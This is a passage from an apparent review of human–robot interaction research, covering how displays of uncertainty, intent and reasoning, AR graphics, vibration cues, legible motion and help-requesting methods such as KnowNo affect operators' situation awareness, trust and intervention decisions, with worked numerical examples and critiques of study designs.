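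Tests of such displays in cars have had mixed results. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews one study in which a simple humanlike symbol for the car's uncertainty raised both situation awareness and trust. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars made people take control sooner but trust the automation less. Lower trust can be appropriate, since a driver should trust a car less when it performs poorly. The review also reports that drawing the car's own planned path increased trust, while drawing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load.

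A bar on the dashboard also doesn't show which object the software is unsure about. Another study in the review addressed this by colouring the objects in the road scene, which improved situation awareness without changing trust or cognitive load. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) cites research on robot-assisted decisions in which the way a robot presented its uncertainty affected people's judgements.

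The uncertainty also has to be right. If a display marks 200 detections as 90% certain, about 180 of them should be correct. Engineers call such a system calibrated, and they can check it by comparing its past estimates with what was really there. *SPIRIT* (2026) describes a remotely operated robot arm designed to meet this requirement. Its operator sees a measure of the robot's confidence in an object's position next to the robot's current share of control, which the operator can change with a foot pedal. The designers prioritized reliable uncertainty over greater accuracy, so that large errors in the estimated position would coincide with high uncertainty. Many neural networks don't meet this standard. For example, a classifier labelled nonsense images with over 99% confidence. Displaying such overconfident scores more clearly would make the operator more certain of wrong answers.

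A display can instead warn that a sensor's data has become poor. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), the interface gave operators a score for noise in the robot's laser readings and sounded a warning when the score rose. The warning gives an operator a reason to check the map against the camera, though it doesn't identify which obstacle is false.

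Some recent evidence supports showing operators both what a robot has measured and where it has no measurements. In *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, Priyadarshan, Pericu and colleagues (2026) had 20 people drive a wheeled robot from another room while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The first version of the display showed only front and rear camera images. The second added a map below them, built from the robot's laser readings, that showed free, occupied and unknown space. With the map, the average time fell from 56.0 to 44.7 seconds and the number of collisions from 0.75 to 0.20 per run.

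That is a drop from 15 collisions to four among 20 people, and one person had six with the cameras alone. The researchers report no significance tests. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so if people generally drove with the cameras first, some of the improvement could come from practice. No one drove with a map that left the unknown areas unmarked, so the benefit may have come entirely from seeing the walls and obstacles. The comparison by Cardinaels and colleagues better isolates the effect of showing uncertainty. People drove more slowly with a shaded area around the predicted path than with the path alone.

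### Augmented reality and a phone map

When an operator works beside the robot, augmented reality (AR) can show information where it applies, such as an arrow on the floor where the robot is about to go. This should leave the operator free to watch the surroundings. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, a Duke University study, tested whether it does in a room where tables, chairs and boxes stood in for a collapsed building.

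A four-legged robot moved around a room and identified stations where a person needed to do a task. Each of the 30 participants followed it and solved a word puzzle at every station. Fifteen had a top-down map on a phone. The other 15 saw AR graphics: a red sphere above the robot that was visible through obstacles, red arrows on the floor showing the robot's next 4.5 metres, and a dashed line showing their own route. They also had a small version of the phone's map in the corner of their view, so both groups had the same information. Many earlier comparisons had not ensured this.

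AR helped with only one level of situation awareness, perceiving the robot. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with AR knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with the phone. AR gave no reliable advantage in understanding what the robot was doing or anticipating where it would go. It also didn't reliably improve any level of awareness of the surroundings, which included a remote-controlled car, an overhead obstacle and a passer-by.

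Even the evidence for better perception comes mostly from that first question. The two later perception questions showed no significant difference, perhaps because one was easy and the other was asked when the robot was close enough to hear. The first question's p-value was 0.02, which misses the 0.017 threshold set by a strict correction for testing three questions. The analysis of all the answers together does support a benefit, but 30 people is a small sample for estimating its size.

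Eye tracking offers an explanation for the lack of improvement elsewhere. These are the shares of the time that people's gaze was resting on something:

| Where people looked | AR | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Graphics placed in the room | 28.3% | – |
| The physical surroundings | 29.8% | 29.4% |

AR nearly halved the time people spent looking at the map, but they spent almost all of the saved time looking at the graphics. People with AR still agreed less strongly that the interface had drawn their attention away from the room. The researchers recommend using fewer graphics, for example by replacing a continuous line on the floor with signs at the main turns. They also suggest that people may need to look at the graphics less once they are used to them, but they could not test this in a single session of about an hour.

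A researcher drove the robot along a fixed route and triggered the graphics that showed it scanning, which kept the timing the same for everyone. The robot did not sense the stations itself. The questions about the robot covered its position, movement and next destination. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where people look when a display surrounds them with information about a robot, but it didn't test whether AR helps them know what a robot has detected.

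### Signals through touch

Touch is an obvious way to avoid competing for the operator's eyes. In a further version of their display, Priyadarshan and colleagues made the operator's hand controllers vibrate when the robot's laser measured something nearby. An obstacle on the left vibrated the left controller, and one on the right vibrated the right. For a distance d between 0.50 and 0.85 metres, the strength was:

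strength = (0.85 − d) / (0.85 − 0.50)

At 0.60 metres the controller vibrated at 71% of full strength, and at 0.50 metres or closer it vibrated at full strength. The vibration indicated the measured distance, and the operator had to do all the braking, whereas the joystick at the Idaho laboratory had vibrated to indicate that the robot was blocking a command.

With the cameras, map and vibration together, people took 41.9 seconds on average, slightly less than with the cameras and map alone. They averaged 0.30 collisions, compared with 0.20 without the vibration, a difference of two collisions across the whole group. The researchers think people drove faster because they trusted the vibration to warn them. Many participants said they had relied on it more than on the video to know when they were too close. Relying on the vibration is reasonable as long as the laser can detect the obstacle.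 The researchers acknowledge that their flat map can omit an overhanging tabletop, and they are working on a 3D version.

Vibration can also help someone who is monitoring a vehicle without steering it. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a vest with 40 small motors. In a simulation, up to three vehicles converged on a self-driving car, or up to three drones converged on another drone. A buzz on the back indicated the direction of each approaching vehicle. For drones, an additional buzz on the chest or abdomen indicated whether the hazard was above or below. Participants monitored with four camera views, the vest alone, or both.

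After each trial, they rated their own situation awareness. The score adds up ratings of understanding and available attention and subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was:

| Mean awareness score | Cameras | Vest | Cameras and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Scores were significantly higher with the vest, alone or combined with the cameras, than with the cameras alone. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. When understanding was scored separately, it was significantly higher than with the cameras alone only when people had both. For the drone, more than half of the vest's advantage over the cameras came from people rating the situation as less demanding, which doesn't mean they knew more about it.

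The participants also reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, but the published results cover only the ratings, not the accuracy of these reports. People wearing the vest with the screens off could have felt well informed without knowing what they had missed. In this experiment they would have missed little, because the simulation triggered the buzzes using exact data on which vehicles were approaching. On a real vehicle, the buzzes would be only as reliable as its detection software, like the boxes in the fog experiment.

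## Showing what the robot intends and when it needs help

An operator can know exactly what a robot has detected and still not know what it will do next. A warehouse robot that has detected a crate might pass it on either side or wait for someone to move it. Designers have tried to make the robot's choice clearer by displaying its goals and reasons, and by making it move in ways that reveal where it is going. They have also built robots that ask for help when they are unsure.

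### State, reasons and predictions

Much of the research on such displays uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, from a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An "agent" here is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. The model takes the three levels of situation awareness and asks what an agent's display must show to support each of them. For a warehouse robot that turns out of its usual aisle, the display might show:

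| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | Going to bay 4 by aisle 7 |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Aisle 6 is closed |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | Arrival in 3 minutes, give or take 1 |

Showing the robot's reasons is most useful when the operator knows something the robot doesn't. If the display says the robot is taking a detour because aisle 6 is closed, an operator who knows the aisle reopened an hour ago can tell that the detour is unnecessary. Without the reason, the detour looks sensible.

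In the usual account of situation awareness, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat the levels of their model as separate pieces of information, so a designer can leave one out. An operator with only seconds to decide might need the proposed action and the predicted outcome but not the reasons.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments that added the levels one at a time. In one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring a simulated robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies. The basic display showed the mule's location, goal and resources, what it had perceived around it, and what it believed its human teammates were doing. The second version added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added predictions of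 its arrival time and resource use, and the fourth added how uncertain the information was.

The researchers tested awareness with questions like those in SAGAT. People understood the mule's reasoning better when the display included the predictions than when it added only the motive, and they were better at anticipating its actions. They also trusted the mule most with the predictions on screen. The review reports no gain from adding only the motive, perhaps because the basic display already showed the strongest influence on the mule's reasoning. Marking the uncertainty brought no further benefit.

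Uncertainty was more useful to people who had to choose between plans. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested a simulated planner that suggested which unmanned vehicles to send on a mission and by which routes. Students did best when they saw the plan, the reasons and the predictions with their uncertainty. They were then most likely to accept the planner's correct suggestions and reject its incorrect ones. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the uncertainty as a separate step:

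| Experiment | Display with the best results | Effect of adding uncertainty | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic mule | State, reasons and predictions | No further benefit | No difference |
| Vehicle planner | All levels, with uncertainty | Not tested separately | No increase |
| Vehicle planner, repeated | All levels, with uncertainty | Better decisions | No increase |

Chen and colleagues had expected workload to rise as displays showed more information, because operators would have more to read. It didn't rise in these three experiments, although people in the repeated planner experiment took longer to respond as the display became fuller. The review also cites an experiment on classifying targets in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but slowed people down and increased their workload. An operator with 25 seconds to choose a route has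 time for some extra reading, but someone deciding whether to stop a moving car may not.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Whether a display improves an operator's reliance on a robot depends on two separate abilities:

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| The robot is wrong | Misuse | Proper disuse, if the operator's alternative is right |

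A display that persuaded operators to accept everything would increase both proper use and misuse. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If a display reveals that a robot is unreliable, the operator should trust the robot less.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether giving people reasons helps them resist bad advice. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

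In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route but not about the alternative. Seeing the reason for a suggestion made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and they chose better routes without any increase in workload. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit. The age was given in two words, which a hurried reader could take to mean either that the report was an hour old or that the fog would last an hour.

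In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons had little effect on complacency. When reasons were on the screen, people who had described themselves in a questionnaire as less prone to complacency did better than the others. The effect was probably weaker because someone who can compare both routes directly has less need of RoboLeader's reason.

A larger experiment separated the two abilities more clearly. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions. A program recommended a vehicle each time and was wrong on a quarter of the missions. For half of the missions, the students had a detailed display of the program's calculations. Bars showed the travel time, fuel use and visibility calculated for each vehicle, with a symbol for every condition the program had taken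 into account. If the program had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from the bar, so a careful student could find the mistake.

With the detailed display, the students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more, but they did not reject incorrect advice more often.

Standard measures of accuracy can hide this. Researchers often use a score called d′ (d-prime) for how well people tell right advice from wrong:

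d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With invented figures for 100 missions, a result of the same kind would look like this:

| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 66 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 81 |
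| d′ | 1.09 | 1.43 |

The score and the number of correct decisions both improve, but the operator still accepts ten wrong recommendations. If the operator's job is to catch the robot's mistakes, the detailed display has not helped.

About half of the students also saw how confident the program was. They had learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels did not help overall. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. Rejecting such advice without checking it is a poor strategy because, with two vehicles to choose from, the other one is right only 40% of the time.

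Confidence information had worked better in an earlier experiment on pilots' decisions about icing, where low-confidence advice was right on only 25% of trials, so pilots could do well simply by rejecting it. When such advice is right 60% of the time, the label is useful only if it prompts the operator to look for a mistake, and the detailed display did not make the students better at using it that way.

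Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) again found that a more transparent display improved accuracy, but feedback designed to correct people's level of trust did not. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That average may not mean much because the tasks and displays differed so widely, and even within the RoboLeader experiments one added detail reversed the effect of another.

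### Showing the program that chooses the robot's actions

A display can also show the rules a robot uses to choose its next action. In *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) designed a robot control program that people without technical training could follow. It consists of separate behaviours, each with conditions that must hold before it can start. For example, the robot has to detect a person and receive the right command before it follows someone.

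The display turned the robot's sensor data into simple facts, such as whether a person was visible, and drew an icon for each. Every behaviour appeared as a box containing the icons for its conditions. In the live version, an icon was green when its condition held and red when it did not, and the display enlarged the box of the behaviour that was running. An operator could therefore see, for example, that the robot was standing still because it had lost sight of the person.

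In an online simulation, 81 people had 30 minutes to teach a robot three regions of a flat. They moved an avatar into the robot's view, typed a command to make it follow, led it to a region and told it they had arrived. All had watched a video about the program and could see its structure. The researchers varied whether people also saw the live information and whether they first built the robot's behaviours in a guided exercise.

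| Condition | People | Taught all three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 20 | 65% |
| Live display | 21 | 81% |
| Guided exercise | 20 | 60% |
| Guided exercise and live display | 20 | 60% |

The live display did not improve people's scores on a test about how the program worked. More of them completed the task (17 out of 21, against 13 out of 20), but the researchers report no significance test, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The guided exercise did improve knowledge, but many people spent so long on it that they had too little time to teach the robot anything.

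The test scores were low. Each question offered three statements, so guessing would average 33%, and people who saw only the structure averaged 39%. Those who had both the exercise and the live display averaged 52%. People who completed the task scored higher than those who didn't, which Hindemith and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge improves interaction. But the test came after the task, so people may have learned how the program worked by succeeding with it.

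One measure in the experiment, how often people moved out of the robot's view, concerns what they thought it could sense. The robot could detect a person only within a certain distance. Among those who completed the task, people with the live display moved out of view 6.7 times on average, compared with 9.2 times for people without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it is still promising, because people learn the limits of the robot's perception as they work when they see an icon change each time it loses sight of them.

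People who rated the robot as less humanlike were more likely to succeed. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that thinking of the robot as a person led users to expect too much flexibility from it, though failure could also have affected the ratings. The strength of the result is unclear because the paper gives the p-value as 0.0158 in a table but 0.0518 in the text.

### Several people and several robots

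When several operators share a group of robots, each also needs to know what the others intend. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had nine pairs of people use tablets to direct nine real robots, which pushed objects into a goal area. Each pair did the task four times, with a different display each time. One display gave no information about the robots' activity, and another drew labels and arrows on the robots in the camera picture. A third had panels at the edge of the screen that listed every robot, every object and the partner's recent commands. It also let people lock an object to show their partner that they planned to move it. The fourth combined the labels and panels.

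People ranked the combined display highest overall and said it gave them the best understanding of their partner's intentions. For understanding what the robots were doing, they preferred the labels alone, and they found the combined display less clear than either of its parts. They trusted the system most with the panels. The choice of display had no significant effect on the points they scored. The pairs improved with practice from game to game, which may have hidden a difference, and nine pairs are too few to detect a small one.

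Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, repeated the comparison with 14 people who directed simulated robots through a web browser. This time people trusted the combined display most, but again points did not differ significantly. Most pairs finished before the eight minutes were up, so scores had little room to improve.

Another 14 people in the same study worked with and without a voice call. They got a better idea of their partner's intentions from talking and of what the robots were doing from the display, and they preferred to have both. The paper prints the same test result for points in both groups, which may be a copying error.

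### Motion that reveals the goal

People near a robot often have no display and must judge its intentions from its movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly.

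Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. The robot starts at S and has reached Q. For each possible goal G, the observer's probability is:

P(G) after seeing the path ∝ P(G) before × exp(−C − V_G(Q) + V_G(S))

C is the cost of the path so far, such as its length. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the least possible costs of reaching the goal from Q and from the start, S. The bigger a detour the robot's path would be on the way to a goal, the less likely that goal becomes.

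Suppose a robot arm could be reaching for cup A or cup B. The observer thinks both equally likely, and each would cost at least 10 from the start. The arm is heading for A and can take a direct path or one that swings away from B:

| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 5 | 5.5 |
| Least remaining cost to A | 5 | 5 |
| Least remaining cost to B | 6 | 8 |
| Weight for A | e^0 = 1 | e^(−0.5) = 0.607 |
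| Weight for B | e^(−1) = 0.368 | e^(−3.5) = 0.030 |
| Probability of A | 73% | 95% |
| Total cost of reaching A | 10 | 10.5 |

For 0.5 extra cost, the observer goes from thinking A is likely to being nearly certain. The cost so far reduces both weights equally, so it doesn't affect the percentages. The observer becomes more certain because the exaggerated path leaves the robot much further from B.

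The percentages depend on how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. If the observer expects less efficiency, so that every cost counts half as much, the two paths give 62% and 82%. The percentages also depend on which goals the observer considers, because a movement that clearly rules out one goal can suggest another. If there were a third cup on the other side of A, and the exaggerated path left the arm equally close to A and the third cup, the probability of A would fall to 49%.

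A more exaggerated path always scores higher in the formula with two goals, but a real observer may stop believing that the robot is heading for either of them. In later work, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far a legible path could depart from an efficient one. In an experiment, Dragan and other colleagues found that people cooperated more smoothly with a robot when its motion was legible than when it was predictable.

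The model also requires the observer and the robot to agree about costs. Suppose a warehouse robot is going to bay A but swings towards bay B to avoid a keep-out zone that exists only in its costmap. The path is efficient given the robot's map, but a worker on the floor sees no obstacle and reasonably infers that the robot is going to B.

A remote operator with a map needs legible motion less, because the display can mark the robot's goal. Legible motion is more useful to pedestrians and co-workers, who have to react to the robot without knowing what its software has planned.

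### When a robot should ask for help

When a robot displays what it intends to do, the operator still has to notice if the intention is wrong. The robot can reduce this burden by asking for help when it is unsure, but its designers have to decide how unsure it must be before it asks. A robot that asks too rarely makes avoidable mistakes, while one that asks too often saves the operator little or no work and may lead them to answer without much thought.

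*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model receives an instruction and a description of the scene, and writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, including an option that the right step isn't listed. The model then assigns a probability to each option, and the robot keeps those that reach a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

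The model's probabilities may be too high or too low, so KnowNo sets the threshold by a method called conformal prediction, which doesn't require them to be accurate. The designers collect N practice tasks like the ones the robot will face, and a person marks the right option in each. The designers record the probability that the model gave to the right option and choose an acceptable error rate ε. They then sort the recorded probabilities from lowest to highest and use the one in position k as the threshold:

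k = ε(N + 1), rounded down

With 19 practice tasks and an error rate of 10%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest probability. Suppose this is 0.22. A person asks the robot to put a bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter:

| Option | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | "Put the bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Metal bowl | 0.05 | 0.38 |
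| Something else | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| What the robot does | Takes the plastic bowl | Asks which bowl |

With this threshold, the options the robot keeps include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided the new task is of the same kind as the 19 practice tasks. Sorting the probabilities of the right options in all 20 tasks would then be equally likely to put the new task's in any of the 20 places. The robot discards the new task's right option only if its probability is the lowest or second lowest, which happens at most two times in 20.

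If the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, the robot also succeeds on at least 90% of tasks. This holds even with a very poor language model, but the robot would then keep many options and ask for help constantly.

If a robot had a 90% chance of keeping the right option at each step of a ten-step task, and the errors were independent, it would keep the right option at every step only 35% of the time. KnowNo avoids this by treating a whole practice task as one example and recording the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step.

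### When the guarantee fails

The promised 90% is an average over tasks, so it can hide poor performance on hard ones. Suppose nine in ten tasks are easy and the robot keeps the right option in 99% of them. It could then keep the right option in only 9% of the hard tasks and still reach 90% overall. An operator who hears that the robot "knows when to ask" would probably expect it to ask most reliably on the hard tasks.

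The figure is also an average over possible sets of practice tasks. With only 19 practice tasks, there is about an 8% chance that the designers get a threshold that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. With 399, the true rate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 90%.

The most serious problem is that the argument about the 20 places fails if the new task differs from the practice tasks in a way that affects the model's probabilities. A robot calibrated in tidy kitchens may give a confident wrong answer in a cluttered one, and the threshold won't make it ask for help. Conformal prediction also can't correct a faulty description of the scene. If the robot's vision software has missed the metal bowl, the language model may not detect any ambiguity, and the robot won't ask about it.

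One response is to adjust the threshold while the robot is in use. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2025), Zhao, Simmons and colleagues describe a robot that learns from a person's corrections and asks for more when its recent predictions have matched them poorly. Their method accounts for people correcting the robot only some of the time. Its guarantee applies to the error rate over a long period, so the robot can still make several mistakes in a row just after conditions change.

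SAFE, the detector that reads a robot policy's activations, also uses conformal prediction, but its guarantee covers false alarms, not missed failures. An operator needs to know which of these errors a guaranteed percentage refers to.

The person who answers can also cause failures by making mistakes. If a robot asks for help on 30% of its tasks and people answer 5% of those requests wrongly, another 1.5% of all tasks could fail, which would lower the guaranteed success rate from 90% to 88.5%. That is a small loss if wrong answers are harmless, but a robot can ask at the right moment and still do something dangerous because of the reply, as may have happened with the school bus in Austin.

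### How the wording of a request shapes the answer

A robot that is unsure whether an aisle is clear could ask "Is aisle 6 clear?", "Aisle 6 looks clear. Proceed?" or "What is in aisle 6?" An operator can agree to the second without forming a separate judgement. The third takes longer to answer but requires the operator to look. The student experiment gives some reason to worry about requests for approval, because the detailed display increased the students' tendency to agree with the program's recommendation. The experiment didn't compare different wordings, though.

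A request that includes the robot's best guess can also make the robot overconfident. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that the person wants the plastic bowl, and the robot asks, "The plastic bowl?" The operator can't tell either and says yes because the robot suggested it. If the software treats the answer as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time, its estimate rises to 93%. The operator added no information, so the software has in effect counted its own guess twice. The robot could avoid this by asking "Which bowl?" before showing its guess.

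An operator whose view is blocked also needs a way to reply "I can't tell", and the robot needs a safe action to take in response. KnowNo similarly includes an option for a step that isn't on the list, without which a person might have to choose the least bad of several wrong steps. Each question should ask about only one fact, unlike the question in Austin.

Even the style of a text box can mislead people about what a robot understands. Hindemith and colleagues gave participants a chat window like those in messaging apps, and some wrote to the robot as if it could hold a conversation, although it understood only certain commands. A button opened a list of these commands, but many people never used it. Others got the robot to follow them to the right region but didn't tell it that they had arrived. The robot couldn't learn the region until they did, so a prompt such as "Is this the place?"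 might have helped them complete the task.

### Explanations and trust

In these experiments, higher trust did not reliably go with better judgement, though designers often treat it as a sign that an explanation has worked. With a fuller display, people trusted the vehicle planner more and made better decisions. The students trusted their program more with the detailed display but caught no more of its errors. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but reported the least trust.

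A fluent explanation is especially likely to raise trust without improving judgement because a system can often produce one just as easily when it is wrong. "I am slowing down because the road is wet" sounds reasonable whether the road is wet or the camera lens is dirty. A driving network's stated reason may also have little connection to the path the car takes.

How much an explanation should change an operator's mind depends on how often a wrong decision comes with an equally convincing one. Suppose a robot is right 75% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right decisions:

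| Wrong decisions with a convincing explanation | Chance the robot is right, given a convincing explanation |
|---|---|
| 85% | 76% |
| 30% | 90% |

In the first case, a convincing explanation should raise the operator's confidence by only one percentage point. Better writing could make explanations even less useful, because if they all sounded convincing, the operator could not use that to judge whether the robot was right.

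An explanation is more useful if it includes something the operator can check. If a robot says "I am slowing down because there is a cyclist on the left", the operator can look left, and an empty road there is evidence of an error. The students in the experiment could likewise have checked for the missing rain symbol, yet they missed the errors as often as before. They had to compare several symbols and numbers within 25 seconds. For each of the three measures, the display also put a green border around the bar of the vehicle the program rated better, and a program error could put the border on the wrong bar. The comparison would have been easier if the display had placed the observed conditions next to the ones the program had counted and highlighted any mismatch.

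## What oversight requires beyond a good display

An operator with a good display still has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a remedy and carry it out in time. Failure at any step can undo success at the others. If an operator managed each step 90% of the time and the steps failed independently, the operator would complete all four only 66% of the time. A better display helps mostly with the first two steps.

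### Why most interventions may be unnecessary

When robot errors are rare, even a skilled operator will mostly step in when nothing is wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one situation in 1,000 is a robot error. The operator catches 90% of errors but also intervenes in 2% of sound situations. If e is the share of situations that are errors, c the share of errors caught and f the share of sound situations interrupted, then:

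share of interventions that are warranted = ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)

With these numbers, about 4% of the operator's interventions are necessary. In 100,000 situations there are 100 errors, and the operator catches 90 of them. The operator also interrupts 1,998 of the 99,900 sound situations. Catching every error would raise the share of necessary interventions only to 4.8%. Cutting unnecessary interventions to 0.2% of sound situations would raise it to 31%.

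An unnecessary stop in an empty aisle delays the robot by a few seconds, but some interventions cause new problems. If one in twenty unnecessary interventions did, the operator would create about 100 new problems while preventing at most 90.

A robot that asks for help changes this arithmetic. Suppose it asks in 500 of the 100,000 situations, those 500 include half of its errors, and the operator looks only when asked:

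| Illustrative figures | Operator watches everything | Operator answers requests |
|---|---|---|
| Situations the operator sees | 100,000 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 55 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 1,998 | 9 |
| Share of interventions warranted | 4% | 83% |

With the second operator, more than half of the errors get through, nearly all because the robot didn't detect them, even though the last two rows make that operator's work look much better. The figures in the first column are also optimistic, since few people could stay alert through 100,000 situations to find 100 errors.

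### Testing the whole chain

Most experiments on displays cover one or two steps of the chain. To test all four, researchers need a robot that really is wrong, an operator who is free to act, and a record of what happened next.

Fault injection creates the error on purpose. With the warehouse robot, a tester could delete every laser reading from the crate before the mapping program receives it. The camera picture would still show the crate, but the planned path would run through it. If the robot is two metres from the crate and moving at half a metre per second, the operator has four seconds to stop it. The tester records when the operator reacts, what they think has gone wrong, which command they give and whether the robot stops short of the crate. An operator who stops the robot in time but blames the planner has misdiagnosed the fault, and may send the robot back down the aisle with the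 same faulty laser data.

A frozen camera picture tests whether the operator is in the habit of checking how old the picture is, and a small error in the robot's heading tests whether they compare the map with the camera picture.

These tests need many runs without a fault, or an operator who stopped the robot every time would get a perfect score. They also need many runs with a fault. An operator would have to catch 29 faults in a row to give good evidence of a catch rate above 90%, because someone whose true rate was 90% would do that a little under 5% of the time.

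People who expect a fault also watch more closely than they would on an ordinary shift. A company with remote assistants could avoid this by mixing recorded requests with known answers into their normal work. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

A test that is easier to run pauses the robot, or a recording of it, and asks the operator to predict its next action. SAGAT also asks people to predict, but this test scores their answers against what the robot actually does next. If the robot drives straight on at 95% of moments, someone who always answers "straight on" scores 95% without looking at the screen. Choosing equal numbers of moments before it goes straight, turns left, turns right and stops lowers that score to 25%. Some of those moments should come just before the robot makes a mistake. Otherwise, a person who expects sensible driving will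 do well without knowing anything about the robot's sensors.

Log replay tests the display separately from the operator. The robot records the data its planner read, the operator's computer records what it drew, and engineers play the two back together. They can search for pairs of moments when the screen looked the same but the robot acted differently. Such a pair would show that the display was inadequate. Replay would also expose ghost obstacles like those in the Autoware reports.

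The recording has to include the operator's display settings, because an operator who had switched off the costmap layer in RViz didn't see the costmap, even though the software could have drawn it. Replay alone can't show which activations mattered in an end-to-end policy.

### Expertise and the timing of interventions

The CSIRO study of robots exploring tunnels comes close to testing the whole chain. Jiang and colleagues had 27 people supervise four prerecorded runs in a simulator. Everyone had the same display and saw the same robot failures. Eleven participants were novices, eleven knew something about robotics or AI but not this simulator, and five had substantial experience.

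In each run the robot eventually had trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel or next to an obstacle on a slope. Participants could step in once, by placing a waypoint on the map, which ended the run. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel it explored.

Novices intervened earliest, usually in response to an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. The other two groups gave the robot more time to recover and intervened closer to the researchers' benchmark, the moment when it had been stuck for ten seconds at the planned failure point. One experienced participant thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered if given a little more time.

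The robot explored more after interventions by the two more knowledgeable groups than after novices' interventions. Novices' help was not significantly better than no help, and some of it made the robot do worse. This was partly because of the remedies they chose. Most people placed the waypoint close to the robot, but the experienced participants also chose a heading that led away from the trouble, while others often chose one that led to a detour. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage it couldn't get through.

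In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its one serious mistake came near the end, when it went back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter unexplored one. Few participants recognised the mistake. The robot was moving normally, so noticing it meant remembering where the robot had been and asking why it was going there again.

Nineteen participants rated out of ten how confident they were in their interventions. Novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A manager who relied on these ratings would have trusted the novices slightly more than the experienced participants.

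The size of these effects is uncertain because only five participants were experienced, and the statistics appear to treat all 108 runs as independent although each person contributed four. Every run contained a failure, so the experiment could not measure how often people would interrupt a robot that was working properly. Failures are rarer in real supervision, so the novices' habit of stepping in early would probably be a greater disadvantage there than it was in the experiment.

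Nearly all participants were willing to help if the robot asked, and most preferred that it ask rather than leave them to spot the problem. This preference seemed strongest among novices, though the effect of expertise was not significant.

### Where operators look

An operator with several robots can miss a problem with one while looking at another. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked the eyes of 12 novices as each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots. Each robot had three camera views, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper, so the screen showed six views at once. The robots did chores in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

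The researchers calculated how strongly each activity drew people's eyes from one robot to the other:

attraction = share of gaze shifts that landed on the activity / share of time the activity took up

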